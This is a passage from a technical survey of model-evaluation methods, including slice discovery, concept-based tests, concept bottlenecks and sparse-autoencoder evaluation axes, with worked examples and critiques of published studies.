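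Yu and colleagues say they care more about a slice's coherence than about how badly the model does on it, as long as performance is low enough, because people need to be able to interpret the slice. Johnson and colleagues had already tested whether coherent slices actually lead people to the right interpretation.

### What 15 people concluded from 60 slices

They trained an image model on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, without deliberately introducing any weaknesses. For photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, they took four slices per object from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four made of randomly chosen errors, 60 slices in all. The random errors represented what a developer might do without a special tool.

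Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning saw 12 slices each. Each slice was a grid of 20 photographs, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. The students didn't know which method had produced the slice. For each one, they described a group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. The study produced 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

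To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank all the photographs of that object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136.

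| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001). PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's by the students' count. The students found both easier to describe than random errors, but about half of their hypotheses from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

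Within the two algorithms' slices, the number of matching photographs had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about these slices. With fewer than 100 hypotheses, the result is compatible with a weak relationship, such as a true correlation of 0.2. But a relationship strong enough to justify using coherence as a stand-in for correctness is unlikely.

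The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' 40 slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The rule for equivalence was generous, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

### How far do these results carry?

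The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers checked the hypotheses. CLIP tends to return clear, typical photographs, which are usually easier for the model. The model found 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% in all the photographs of broccoli. The researchers used those 100 typical photographs as the comparison sample so that both samples were similarly easy. They also tried two alternatives.

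| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with typical photographs | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Compare with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| As above, but search for photographs that fit the description better than the object's name | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The three methods always rank in the same order, and Domino always does significantly better than random errors. But 73% is not a reliable figure for how often people describe Domino's slices correctly. The checking may also have favoured Domino, because CLIP both formed Domino's slices and retrieved the photographs used to test the descriptions.

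The statistical tests treat each hypothesis as an independent observation, even though three came from each slice and up to 12 from each student. Opinions about the same slice are likely to be related, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. Each method also had only 20 slices.

The study also covers a single model and a simple task. Radiologists or content moderators might notice things in a slice that students would miss, or they might disagree even more. The students saw only a fixed grid of 20 photographs. Several asked for more, and one wanted to retrieve other images to test a hypothesis.

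### Why a coherent slice can still mislead

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the wrong hypotheses arise partly because the algorithms look for errors, so the photographs they return may not be typical of the group a person would name.

Suppose a model gets 10% of all images wrong. Trains standing at a platform appear in 400 images, and the model gets 40 of those wrong, also 10%. An algorithm returns 20 of the 400, including 15 that the model got wrong.

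| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trains at platforms | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Shown to the evaluator | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Not shown | 380 | 25 | 6.6% |

Every image in the slice shows a train at a platform, and the model fails on three quarters of them. The evaluator wrongly reports that the model has trouble with trains at platforms, when across all such images it does no worse than on anything else. Plumb and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people and an algorithm returns only the 10% it got wrong.

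An ordinary significance test would make the problem worse by treating the 20 images as a random sample. Under that assumption, the chance of 15 or more errors would be less than one in ten billion. But the algorithm had 40 errors to choose from, and it selected them because they were errors. Domino's γ influences the strength of this effect, since a high value can separate trains the model missed from very similar trains it detected.

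Grading a fresh random sample of trains at platforms would expose the mistake. Among 40 new images, the evaluator should expect about 4 errors if the true rate is 10%, and about 12 if it is 30%. The 380 images that the algorithm left out would be a less fair test, because the algorithm has already picked out many of the errors.

A slice that fails the check may still contain a real weakness that the evaluator described too broadly. For example, the model might struggle only with trains at platforms in deep shadow. To test this, the evaluator could embed new images and grade the model on those that fall in the same region as the slice, without using its predictions to decide which ones belong. If the error rate is high there too, the region is a real weakness and needs a better description. If it is near 10%, the original slice was probably a product of the search.

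Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people run such checks while they are still forming a hypothesis. They propose showing images that count against the hypothesis, such as ones where the model easily detected a train at a platform. Most existing tools instead retrieve more examples like the ones that prompted the hypothesis.

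## What does testing by concepts add?

Testing by concepts starts with a description of the slice, whereas slice discovery ends with descriptions, and Johnson and colleagues found that those descriptions were often wrong. The evaluator chooses a property that people can recognise, such as negation or talk about politics, and finds out how the model handles it. The evaluator may write test sentences, collect real examples, or look for the property in the model's activations. The slice has a clear name from the start, but its contents still depend on how the evaluator turns the name into a test.

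### Writing tests for a named ability

Programmers routinely test each part of a program separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this practice to language models with CheckList, a table whose rows are abilities, such as vocabulary and negation, and whose columns are types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive.

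Templates generate the test sentences in bulk. One template combines a negation, a positive verb and a thing to produce sentences like "I didn't love the food". Google's commercial sentiment model misclassified 76.4% of them. Microsoft's and Amazon's models misclassified all sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and Google's misclassified 90.4% of them. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

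The products date from 2019, so these failure rates are out of date. A high failure rate can also come from a mismatch between the test and the model. BERT, an early language model, failed 94.6% of the tests that used short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Its training data for this task had only positive and negative labels, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" fell between a third and two thirds. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT understood the sentences.

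### One concept, several test sets

Templates also produce sentences that people may never write. In *Kaleidoscope*, Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) compared templates with real comments to test whether a content-moderation model would flag political comments, which the Reddit forum r/funny doesn't allow. They used CheckList to fill in templates about politicians, political groups and political issues, and Errudite, a tool that filters text by linguistic features, to select real comments that named a politician.

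Their own tool, Kaleidoscope, starts from a few examples. The researchers searched for "Trump", picked comments that fitted the concept, and had the tool retrieve others with similar embeddings. They added the ones that belonged and searched again. This found comments they hadn't thought to look for, such as ones about a "gun-owning republican".

| Source of the political comments | Number | Share the model failed to flag |
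|---|---|---|
| CheckList templates (two sets) | 30,600 and 8,800 | 99% and 86% |
| Errudite | 124 | 80% |
| Kaleidoscope | 272 | 66% |

All four figures describe the same model and the same named category. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model flagged more of the real comments because political comments on r/funny are often aggressive. If so, it was reacting to insults, and even the 34% it flagged is poor evidence that it recognises politics. The 66% is also not the true rate for the forum, because the researchers chose the comments by hand, starting from one search term.

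The same problem affects tests that swap a word. A participant in the user study collected examples of homophobic and transphobic attacks, and the model was 25.3% less likely to flag the transphobic ones. But when the participant replaced "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic comments, the predictions didn't change significantly. The swap isolates the effect of the word, while the comparison of real comments also includes everything else that differs between the two kinds of attack. A moderator deciding whether to use the model needs the comparison of real comments, and a developer looking for the cause needs both results.

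Thirteen Reddit users and moderators tried Kaleidoscope, and several changed their concepts as they read. One started with "racism" and ended with separate sets for openly offensive comments and for racist views expressed in long arguments. The tool worked badly for concepts that were rare in the data. A participant who wanted positive discussions of LGBT topics on r/funny kept getting negative ones.

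### Measuring a concept inside the model

Both of those approaches look only at what a model does. Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, look at its activations. To measure "striped", a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The direction **v** that separates the two sets is the concept activation vector. The researcher then checks whether moving in this direction would raise the model's score for a class such as "zebra":

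TCAV score = (number of zebra images x for which ∇h(x) · **v** > 0) / (number of zebra images).

Here h is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations, and ∇h(x) · **v** is how fast h rises as the activations move along **v**. A score near 1 suggests that stripes count in favour of "zebra".

The result of a concept test can depend on the layer tested. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that a concept's vectors weren't equivalent across a model's layers. In one test, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next.

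The method can also raise false alarms. Suppose an audit set has 100 photographs of melanomas and 100 of harmless moles, and the rim of a microscope lens is visible in 80 of the melanoma photographs but in none of the mole photographs. Suppose too that a layer records only whether the photograph shows a melanoma. A classifier trained on that layer to detect the rim can predict "lens" for every melanoma and "no lens" for every mole, and be right for 180 of the 200 photographs, or 90%. Always predicting "no lens" would be right for only 60%, so the layer seems to represent the lens even though it doesn't. If the rim had been visible in 40 photographs of each kind, the classifier could have done no better than 60%.

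Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated this with a skin-cancer model that had never seen a microscope lens in training. They pasted the lens into more and more of the melanoma photographs in the audit set, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's apparent importance, measured with a linear classifier, rose to as much as 12% of the total for 18 concepts and diagnoses, about twice an even share. In a similar test with a timestamp the model had never seen, the result from one kind of concept activation vector varied between 0.5% and 11% as the audit set changed.

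Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts, the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder, and it assigns any overlap to whichever contributes most. In the example above, the overlap would go to the diagnosis. ICON put the importance of both artefacts below 1% in the last two layers. However, the overlap rule may understate the importance of a weaker concept that the model does use.

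An evaluator can use the unexplained remainder as a sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete. It doesn't show which concepts are missing, though, and Rane and colleagues note that it also grows when the model represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture.

### Building a model out of concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, are trained to use named concepts, so nobody has to search for concepts after training. One part of the model predicts whether each concept is present, and a second part predicts the answer from those predictions alone. A bird classifier might first predict "black bill" and "medium size", then the species. People can change a predicted concept by hand and see how the answer changes.

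However, a concept prediction can contain information beyond the concept itself. Suppose two species both have yellow bills, and the first part gives "yellow bill" a probability of 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for the other. Both predictions are correct, but the second part can use the difference in probability to tell the species apart, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore warns that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee that a concept means what its name suggests.

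*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information about the answer a predicted concept carries than its true value does. The figure was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.108 for a version called ProbCBM. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but this is not a strength, because ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The comparison used one training run of each design.

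### How CB-SLICE groups and names errors

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use concept bottlenecks for slice discovery in *CB-SLICE*. They reason that if a model's answer depends only on concepts, then the concepts should also explain its errors. To limit leakage, they round each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before the second part of the model uses it.

The method first looks for the concepts that matter most to the model's wrong answers. For each error and each concept, it sets the concept to 0 and then to 1, and measures how far the prediction moves. If ĉ is the probability that the model gives the concept, ŷ is its original prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after the change, the score is

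T = (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is 0 when two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model that uses unrounded concepts gives one concept a probability of 0.8 and predicts probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) for two classes.

| Concept set to | New prediction | Divergence | Weight | Contribution |
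|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.335 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

The score is about 0.07, and nearly all of it comes from setting the concept to 0. If the concepts were rounded, the first row would contribute nothing to it, because the model already treats 0.8 as 1.

Using the model's own probabilities as weights is a weakness. If the concept is absent, setting it to 0 is the right correction, but that correction gets a weight of only 0.2. If the model had been 99% sure that the concept was present, the same change in the prediction would have contributed only 0.003. The score can therefore rank a concept low because the model is confidently wrong about it. The data include the true value of every concept, so the researchers could have measured the effect of the actual correction.

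For each class, CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts. It then clusters the errors, using the log-odds of those concepts as coordinates. Like Domino, it fits a mixture model, with extra terms that favour clusters whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. A cluster might collect images in which the model predicted a 2 where there was a 3.

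To name a cluster, the method changes each concept again, but now measures how much the change affects an image's membership in the cluster. The cluster's description lists the concepts with the largest effect and whether the model predicted each one correctly.

The descriptions distinguish two causes of failure. In MNIST-Sum, one of the test datasets, the task is to add two handwritten digits. In one cluster, the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6, so better training on handwritten 3s might help. In another, it recognised both digits as 1 but got the sum wrong. Almost all its training examples of 1 + 1 had been coloured red, and these weren't. The remedy is to add examples of 1 + 1 in other colours.

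### How well does it recover known groups?

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each with two groups on which the model was known to do badly. In Waterbirds, for instance, these are land birds photographed against water and water birds photographed against land. The table gives results for models whose two parts were trained one after the other. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belonged to the known group, and the second is the percentage for the whole slice.

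| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72% / 17% | 22% / 13% | 20% / 25% | 78% / 70% |
| CelebA (faces) | 63% / 45% | 49% / 17% | 55% / 51% | 92% / 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 70% / 51% | 83% / 69% | 60% / 49% | 82% / 76% |
| MNIST-Sum | 44% / 20% | 17% / 9% | 50% / 56% | 95% / 90% |

CB-SLICE has the best whole-slice figure on every dataset, and only GEORGE on MetaShift matches it on the top ten. But part of its lead comes from clustering only errors, while its competitors also have to handle images that the model got right.

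The published accuracies for Waterbirds allow a rough estimate of how much this helps. The model made about 115 errors on 3,696 photographs. The two known groups made up 5% of the photographs but about 44% of the errors. Sorting the errors only by the true kind of bird would produce one group of 31 land birds, about 28 of them on water, and another of 84 water birds, about 23 of them on land. Those two shares average 59%, which is closer to CB-SLICE's 70% than to Domino's 17%.

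The methods also returned different numbers of slices. Only the best match for each known group counts, so a method that returns more slices has more chances to find a good match. On CelebA, CB-SLICE returned 16 slices and Domino returned 2, because the researchers chose the numbers by different rules. The groups themselves are also somewhat unclear. The researchers define one CelebA group as women with heavy makeup, but they report that the model was less accurate on women without lipstick (68%) than on women with it (98%).

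The method also works only on concept bottlenecks. On MetaShift, an ordinary network correctly classified 76% of the dogs photographed indoors, while the concept bottleneck correctly classified only 48%. A developer who built a bottleneck to diagnose an ordinary network would be studying a different model with its own failures.

### Why the benchmarks favour named groups

To score a slice discovery method, researchers need to know which slices it should find. They usually define these slices using attributes that people have already labelled, such as hair colour or background. This gives an advantage to any method that uses the same labels.

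On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues gave the model 112 concepts for parts of birds and four for backgrounds: bamboo forest, forest, lake and ocean. The known failing groups are defined by background, so the concept list already included what was needed to describe them. The other three datasets have the same problem, with concepts such as "blonde hair", "outdoors" and "red". HiBug2, which searches for combinations of up to three concepts with low accuracy, also received the true concept labels and still did worse than CB-SLICE, so access to the labels can't fully explain CB-SLICE's lead. However, neither method had to find a failure that its concept list couldn't describe.

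Suppose a model fails on water birds in front of trees, land birds in front of lakes, and photographs with a kind of camera noise that nobody has labelled. One method finds the two background groups and scores 100% on the benchmark. Another finds the land birds in front of lakes and the camera noise. It scores 50% and ranks lower, even though it has also found two real weaknesses, including the one the evaluator was less likely to know about.

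High scores on such a benchmark show that a method can recover failures people have already named, but are not evidence that it finds new ones. One harder test would be to remove the four background concepts from the list and see whether CB-SLICE still separates the birds on water. Konforti and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method in several experiments, but did not run this test.

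They did examine slices that matched no known group, including the one in which the model read 3 as 2, but judged them only by inspection because there were no right answers to compare them with. Even this discovery was limited to the concepts in the vocabulary. "2 on the right" and "3 on the right" describe the confusion, but no concept covers the handwriting style that may have caused it. As with other discovered slices, testing the model on new images, in this case of handwritten 3s, could show whether the weakness is real.

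### A vocabulary for judging safety

Image datasets often come with labelled attributes, but safety data for language models usually has only broad categories. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a finer vocabulary to explain why annotators disagree about which texts are unsafe. They asked GPT-4o to list the safety-relevant words and phrases in texts from the BeaverTails dataset. After removing near-duplicates and merging related terms, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" into "ammunition", they had 483 concepts. An embedding model then marked about ten of them as present in each text.

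The researchers fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. In one version, every concept has a weight of zero or more, and a text counts as unsafe if the weights of its concepts reach a threshold. When GPT-4o was the annotator, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33 and "evasion techniques" had a weight of 0.86. The other version is a list of rules, and a text counts as unsafe if it meets any one of them. Both versions treat a text as safe by default, so no concept can make it safer.

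As a check, Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The model fitted to the first copy relied on drug concepts, and the model fitted to the second relied on weapon concepts. The researchers also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts responsible, and the annotators' new labels matched the fitted models' predictions in a majority of cases. But some edits only added a note that the text was fictional, which is a poor test of whether the concepts mattered.

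Across annotators and datasets, the simple models reproduced between 71% and 91% of the labels. Because many texts are safe, agreement can be high even when many unsafe texts are missed. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the rules missed between 38% and 52% of the texts labelled unsafe, depending on the annotator.

Some rules are also suspicious. In the rules fitted to GPT-4o on WildGuardMix, "vaccination" alone was enough for a text to count as unsafe. Perhaps most of the texts about vaccines in that dataset contained misinformation, so the concept stood in for misinformation, much as the microscope lens did for melanoma. A rule that treats "weaponry" as unsafe would probably also flag a refusal to help build a weapon.

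Topics alone were not enough when the researchers studied human annotators. They used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. For this dataset they made a separate list of concepts that included what the user and the model were doing, such as "model: changing the subject". They then compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

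Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although they were told to judge only the model's response. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, which the experts had considered safe. The first disagreement calls for clearer instructions, but the second is about what a safe response is, and it affects any slice of "unsafe responses" that an evaluator builds from such labels. If one group of annotators counts evasive answers as failures and another doesn't, the model's failure rate will depend on who labelled its responses.

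### Do people notice when a concept is wrong?

Evaluators can inspect examples of a concept to check whether it means what they think. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how well people do this. The study used a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Thirty-three participants each saw 60 photographs, along with the AI's decision and five image snippets that supposedly showed the concept behind it. They rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

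For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, a precise concept would consist of photographs of other people walking on tracks, but most of the concepts were wrong or imprecise.

| Concept | What the snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| General | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
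| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants clearly noticed when a concept ignored the tracks. Müller also expected them to prefer the general concept to the one with the wrong action, since an AI that recognises anyone on the tracks detects what makes the situation dangerous, but ratings for the two concepts didn't differ significantly. Participants who mentioned variety among the snippets when explaining their ratings mostly complained about it.

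The participants may have thought that the action didn't matter, which is reasonable when someone is on a railway line. They were also novices, and Müller made the concepts by hand, so a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. But the participants knew in advance that the tracks were important. An evaluator looking at an unfamiliar failure may not know which feature matters, and if they prefer uniform examples, they could choose a concept that is consistently wrong over one that is broad and correct.

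## Can a model's internal features serve as evaluation axes?

Testing by concepts requires someone to choose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies its own list of features, and an evaluator can use each as an axis without deciding what to look for first. Bohacek and colleagues do this with Competency Gaps, a method they released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They use it to look for features on which a model scores badly and features that a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, hardly activates.

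### How Competency Gaps scores a feature

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the SAE gives each feature a value at every token. Competency Gaps first averages a feature's values over all the tokens of an input. If aᵢ is this average for input i, the benchmark's coverage of the feature is

coverage = Σ aᵢ / (the mean of Σ aᵢ over all features),

where the sums run over the benchmark's inputs. A coverage of 1 means that the benchmark activates this feature as much as it activates the average feature. If mᵢ is the model's score on input i, from 0 to 1, the feature's performance score is

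performance = Σ mᵢaᵢ / Σ aᵢ.

This is an average of the model's scores in which an input counts more the more strongly it activates the feature. Here is a benchmark of three questions:

| Question | Model's score | Activation | Score × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The model's accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, but the feature's score is 0.2/1.0, or 20%, because the question the model got wrong counts eight times as much as either of the others.

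The researchers combine benchmarks by taking the plain mean of the benchmarks' figures, so a benchmark of 500 questions counts as much as one of 10,000. A benchmark that never activates the feature counts as zero in the coverage score and is left out of the performance score.

The evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold above which a feature counts as active, but averaging over tokens dilutes brief activations in long inputs. If a feature has a value of 10 on a single token and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1 in a ten-token question but only 0.01 in a 1,000-token document. Bohacek and colleagues reasonably average so that long inputs don't dominate the results, but one harmful request among many harmless paragraphs would barely raise a document's score on a "harmful request" feature.

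### What it found in five small models

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All five have about eight billion parameters or fewer, so they are far smaller than today's leading models. The ten main benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias.

For Llama, the features with the highest coverage included one for discussions of English football, especially Manchester teams. Together, the benchmarks failed to activate 314 features, including "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Individually, all but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the features, though there is no reason for a mathematics test to cover most of them.

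Coverage findings are fairly easy to check, because anyone can search a benchmark for the missing topic. Using Qwen's features, the researchers noticed that questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost never activated the features for "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" together. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. The researchers also found little coverage of compilation and computer security in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and none of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool.

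Other coverage results look wrong. For the DeepSeek version of Llama, none of the ten benchmarks activated the feature labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although one of them, MATH, contains trigonometry problems. Either the label is wrong or the feature misses much of what the label describes.

Llama did best on features related to programming and eagerness to help. The features it did worst on included polite refusal ("The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests"), professional boundaries, and time, such as historical dates and cooking times. Qwen also did badly on a feature for time-related words.

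Llama's low score on the refusal feature means only that it often answered incorrectly when a question activated that feature. The score doesn't show that Llama is bad at refusing requests, because none of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model refuses requests. Perhaps the questions that activated the feature were about social stereotypes, which may resemble inappropriate requests. Bohacek and colleagues warn that activating a concept isn't the same as being competent at it. To find out how well Llama refuses, an evaluator would have to give it requests that it ought to refuse.

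### Are the gaps real?

The researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of every benchmark. For Llama, the standard deviation was 0.014 for performance scores and 0.025 for coverage. The results therefore don't depend much on which questions the benchmarks include. But every run used the same SAE, so this test couldn't show whether another SAE would supply the same features.

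In a second test, they took the 100 features with the best scores and removed the 100 inputs most closely associated with them. The median performance score fell by 0.6%. Doing the same for the 100 worst features raised it by 1.3%. However, this would happen with almost any set of features, because the inputs behind a high score are mostly ones the model got right, and removing correct answers lowers the average.

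A more useful check started from a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names", on which Qwen did badly. The researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without naming them and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. Qwen answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them. Changing the input and measuring the result is the right kind of test, but this one is small. If the names had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The test also doesn't separate the effect of foreign names from that of names in general, which would require a third version with names like Emma and Jack.

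Bohacek and colleagues also compared Competency Gaps with two existing tools: garak, which probes models for security and safety weaknesses, and AutoDetect, which uses language models to write and grade test questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro match each tool's categories to features. For Llama, Competency Gaps flagged all 3 of the categories that garak had found weak, and 42 of the 43 that AutoDetect had. But it flagged 115 of AutoDetect's 116 categories in all, and for Gemma it flagged all 11 of the garak categories in the comparison. Because it flagged nearly every category, it would have found nearly all the known weaknesses whichever categories they were in.

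Outside garak's categories, it flagged more than 8,000 other features for Llama and more than 10,000 for Gemma, whose SAE has only about 16,000. One likely reason is that many features respond to very few questions. The basic definition of a gap is a score close to zero, with no minimum number of questions. If a model gets 40% of its answers wrong, a feature that responds to just one question has a 40% chance of scoring zero. In some tables, the researchers include only features that activate on at least 50 inputs, across five or more benchmarks, and an evaluator would be wise to set a similar minimum everywhere.

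Even with plenty of data, an SAE cannot produce a feature for a concept the model does not represent. A model that had never learned to recognise sarcasm, for example, would have no "sarcasm" feature, and its mistakes on sarcastic texts would be scattered among other features.

The other limit is that a feature may respond mostly to hard questions. Suppose a model scores 30% when its results are weighted by how strongly each question activates its calculus feature. The evaluator could give the same questions to a second model of similar overall ability and weight its results by the first model's activations. If the second model also scores 30%, the questions are probably just hard, but if it scores 70%, the first model has a weakness of its own.

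### Slicing by the difference between two models

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) builds the comparison between models into its features, looking for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another.

The researchers represent each word by 770 numbers. Longformer, a separate model, supplies 768 of these, which describe the word in its context. The other two are the probabilities the two tested models gave the word. The researchers then train an SAE with 3,000 features on these lists. Since the SAE could reconstruct a list quite well while ignoring two of its 770 numbers, they scale up the probabilities until these make up 70% of the list's total magnitude.

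A feature counts as a difference between the models if, for the words that activate it most, the median difference in probability is above 0.1 or one probability is typically more than e ≈ 2.7 times the other. With the second test, the method can also pick up differences on rare words, such as probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each feature and reviewed the labels in a second round. Tjuatja and Neubig then corrected inaccurate labels and discarded features whose words had nothing in common.

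The researchers tried the method on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The method still showed differences between them, for example in how well they predicted certain kinds of formatting and sentence structure. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 13.91, worse overall than the version it came from, but chat models were better at predicting some kinds of dialogue.

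These axes can't reveal a weakness that both models share. They also measure how well a model predicts text rather than whether its answers are right. The SAE learns from the same probabilities that the researchers later use to select features, so a difference needs checking on new text, just like a slice from Domino.

### Do the features have to come from the tested model?

Bohacek and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a model's own features to a general text embedding. First, an outside embedding may divide the questions in ways that don't correspond to anything in the tested model. Second, the embedding's coordinates are hard to interpret, whereas only a few SAE features are active at once and each can have a label. BehaviorBox weakens the second reason, since it gets readable features from an outside embedding by training an SAE on it.

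One of their own results casts some doubt on the first reason. They reanalysed Llama's answers using Gemma's activations and Gemma's SAE, and found similar themes. For example, the worst features included "Explaining time requirements and duration" in Llama's SAE and "Dates and numeric sequences" in Gemma's. They take this as evidence that the method is robust and can work on models that have no SAE. But Gemma's features are also an outside representation when they are used to sort questions for Llama. If they reveal the same weaknesses, then finding those weaknesses doesn't require knowing how Llama represents the questions.

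The similarity may not mean much, however. The researchers stress that they matched themes, not individual features, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they paired "Mathematical differentiation operators and notation" with "Numerical values, counts or measurements". Two lists of thousands of labels will contain some similar pairs by chance. Both analyses also used the same questions and scores, so any agreement could come from the benchmarks.

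A direct test would be to hold out some of the questions and compare how well Llama's own features, Gemma's features and an ordinary text embedding predict Llama's errors on them. If Llama's own features predicted them clearly better, that would be a good reason to do the extra work of training an SAE for each model.

### Does a feature respond whenever it should?

A feature's strongest examples show what activates it, but not what it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures the misses. Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 passages that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, so a bad label couldn't distort the result.

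In a test of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, most of the features did well. But among 1,347 that were easy to interpret by a standard automatic test, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to no more than a fifth. An evaluator who read only the strongest examples of these features would see a clear theme and have no reason to suspect that the features missed so many passages.

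To check whether the new passages had failed to activate a feature because they weren't similar enough to its real examples, people compared 62 of the failed passages with those examples, without knowing which kind of passage they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so when a specific feature such as "algebra" is active, the SAE can leave the broader "mathematics" feature off. For example, a model might get 40 of 100 algebra questions wrong on a test, and 10 of 100 other mathematics questions. If the "mathematics" feature is inactive on the algebra questions, its slice leaves out the area where the model is weakest and has an error rate of 10%, while the true rate for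 mathematics is 25%.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. But these averages cover only fairly common features, because Tian and colleagues tested a feature only if it activated on at least 15 passages from two million tokens and also responded to shortened versions of those passages. These conditions excluded 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. That leaves rare features untested, including any that respond to unusual but dangerous requests.

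### Would another SAE supply the same axes?

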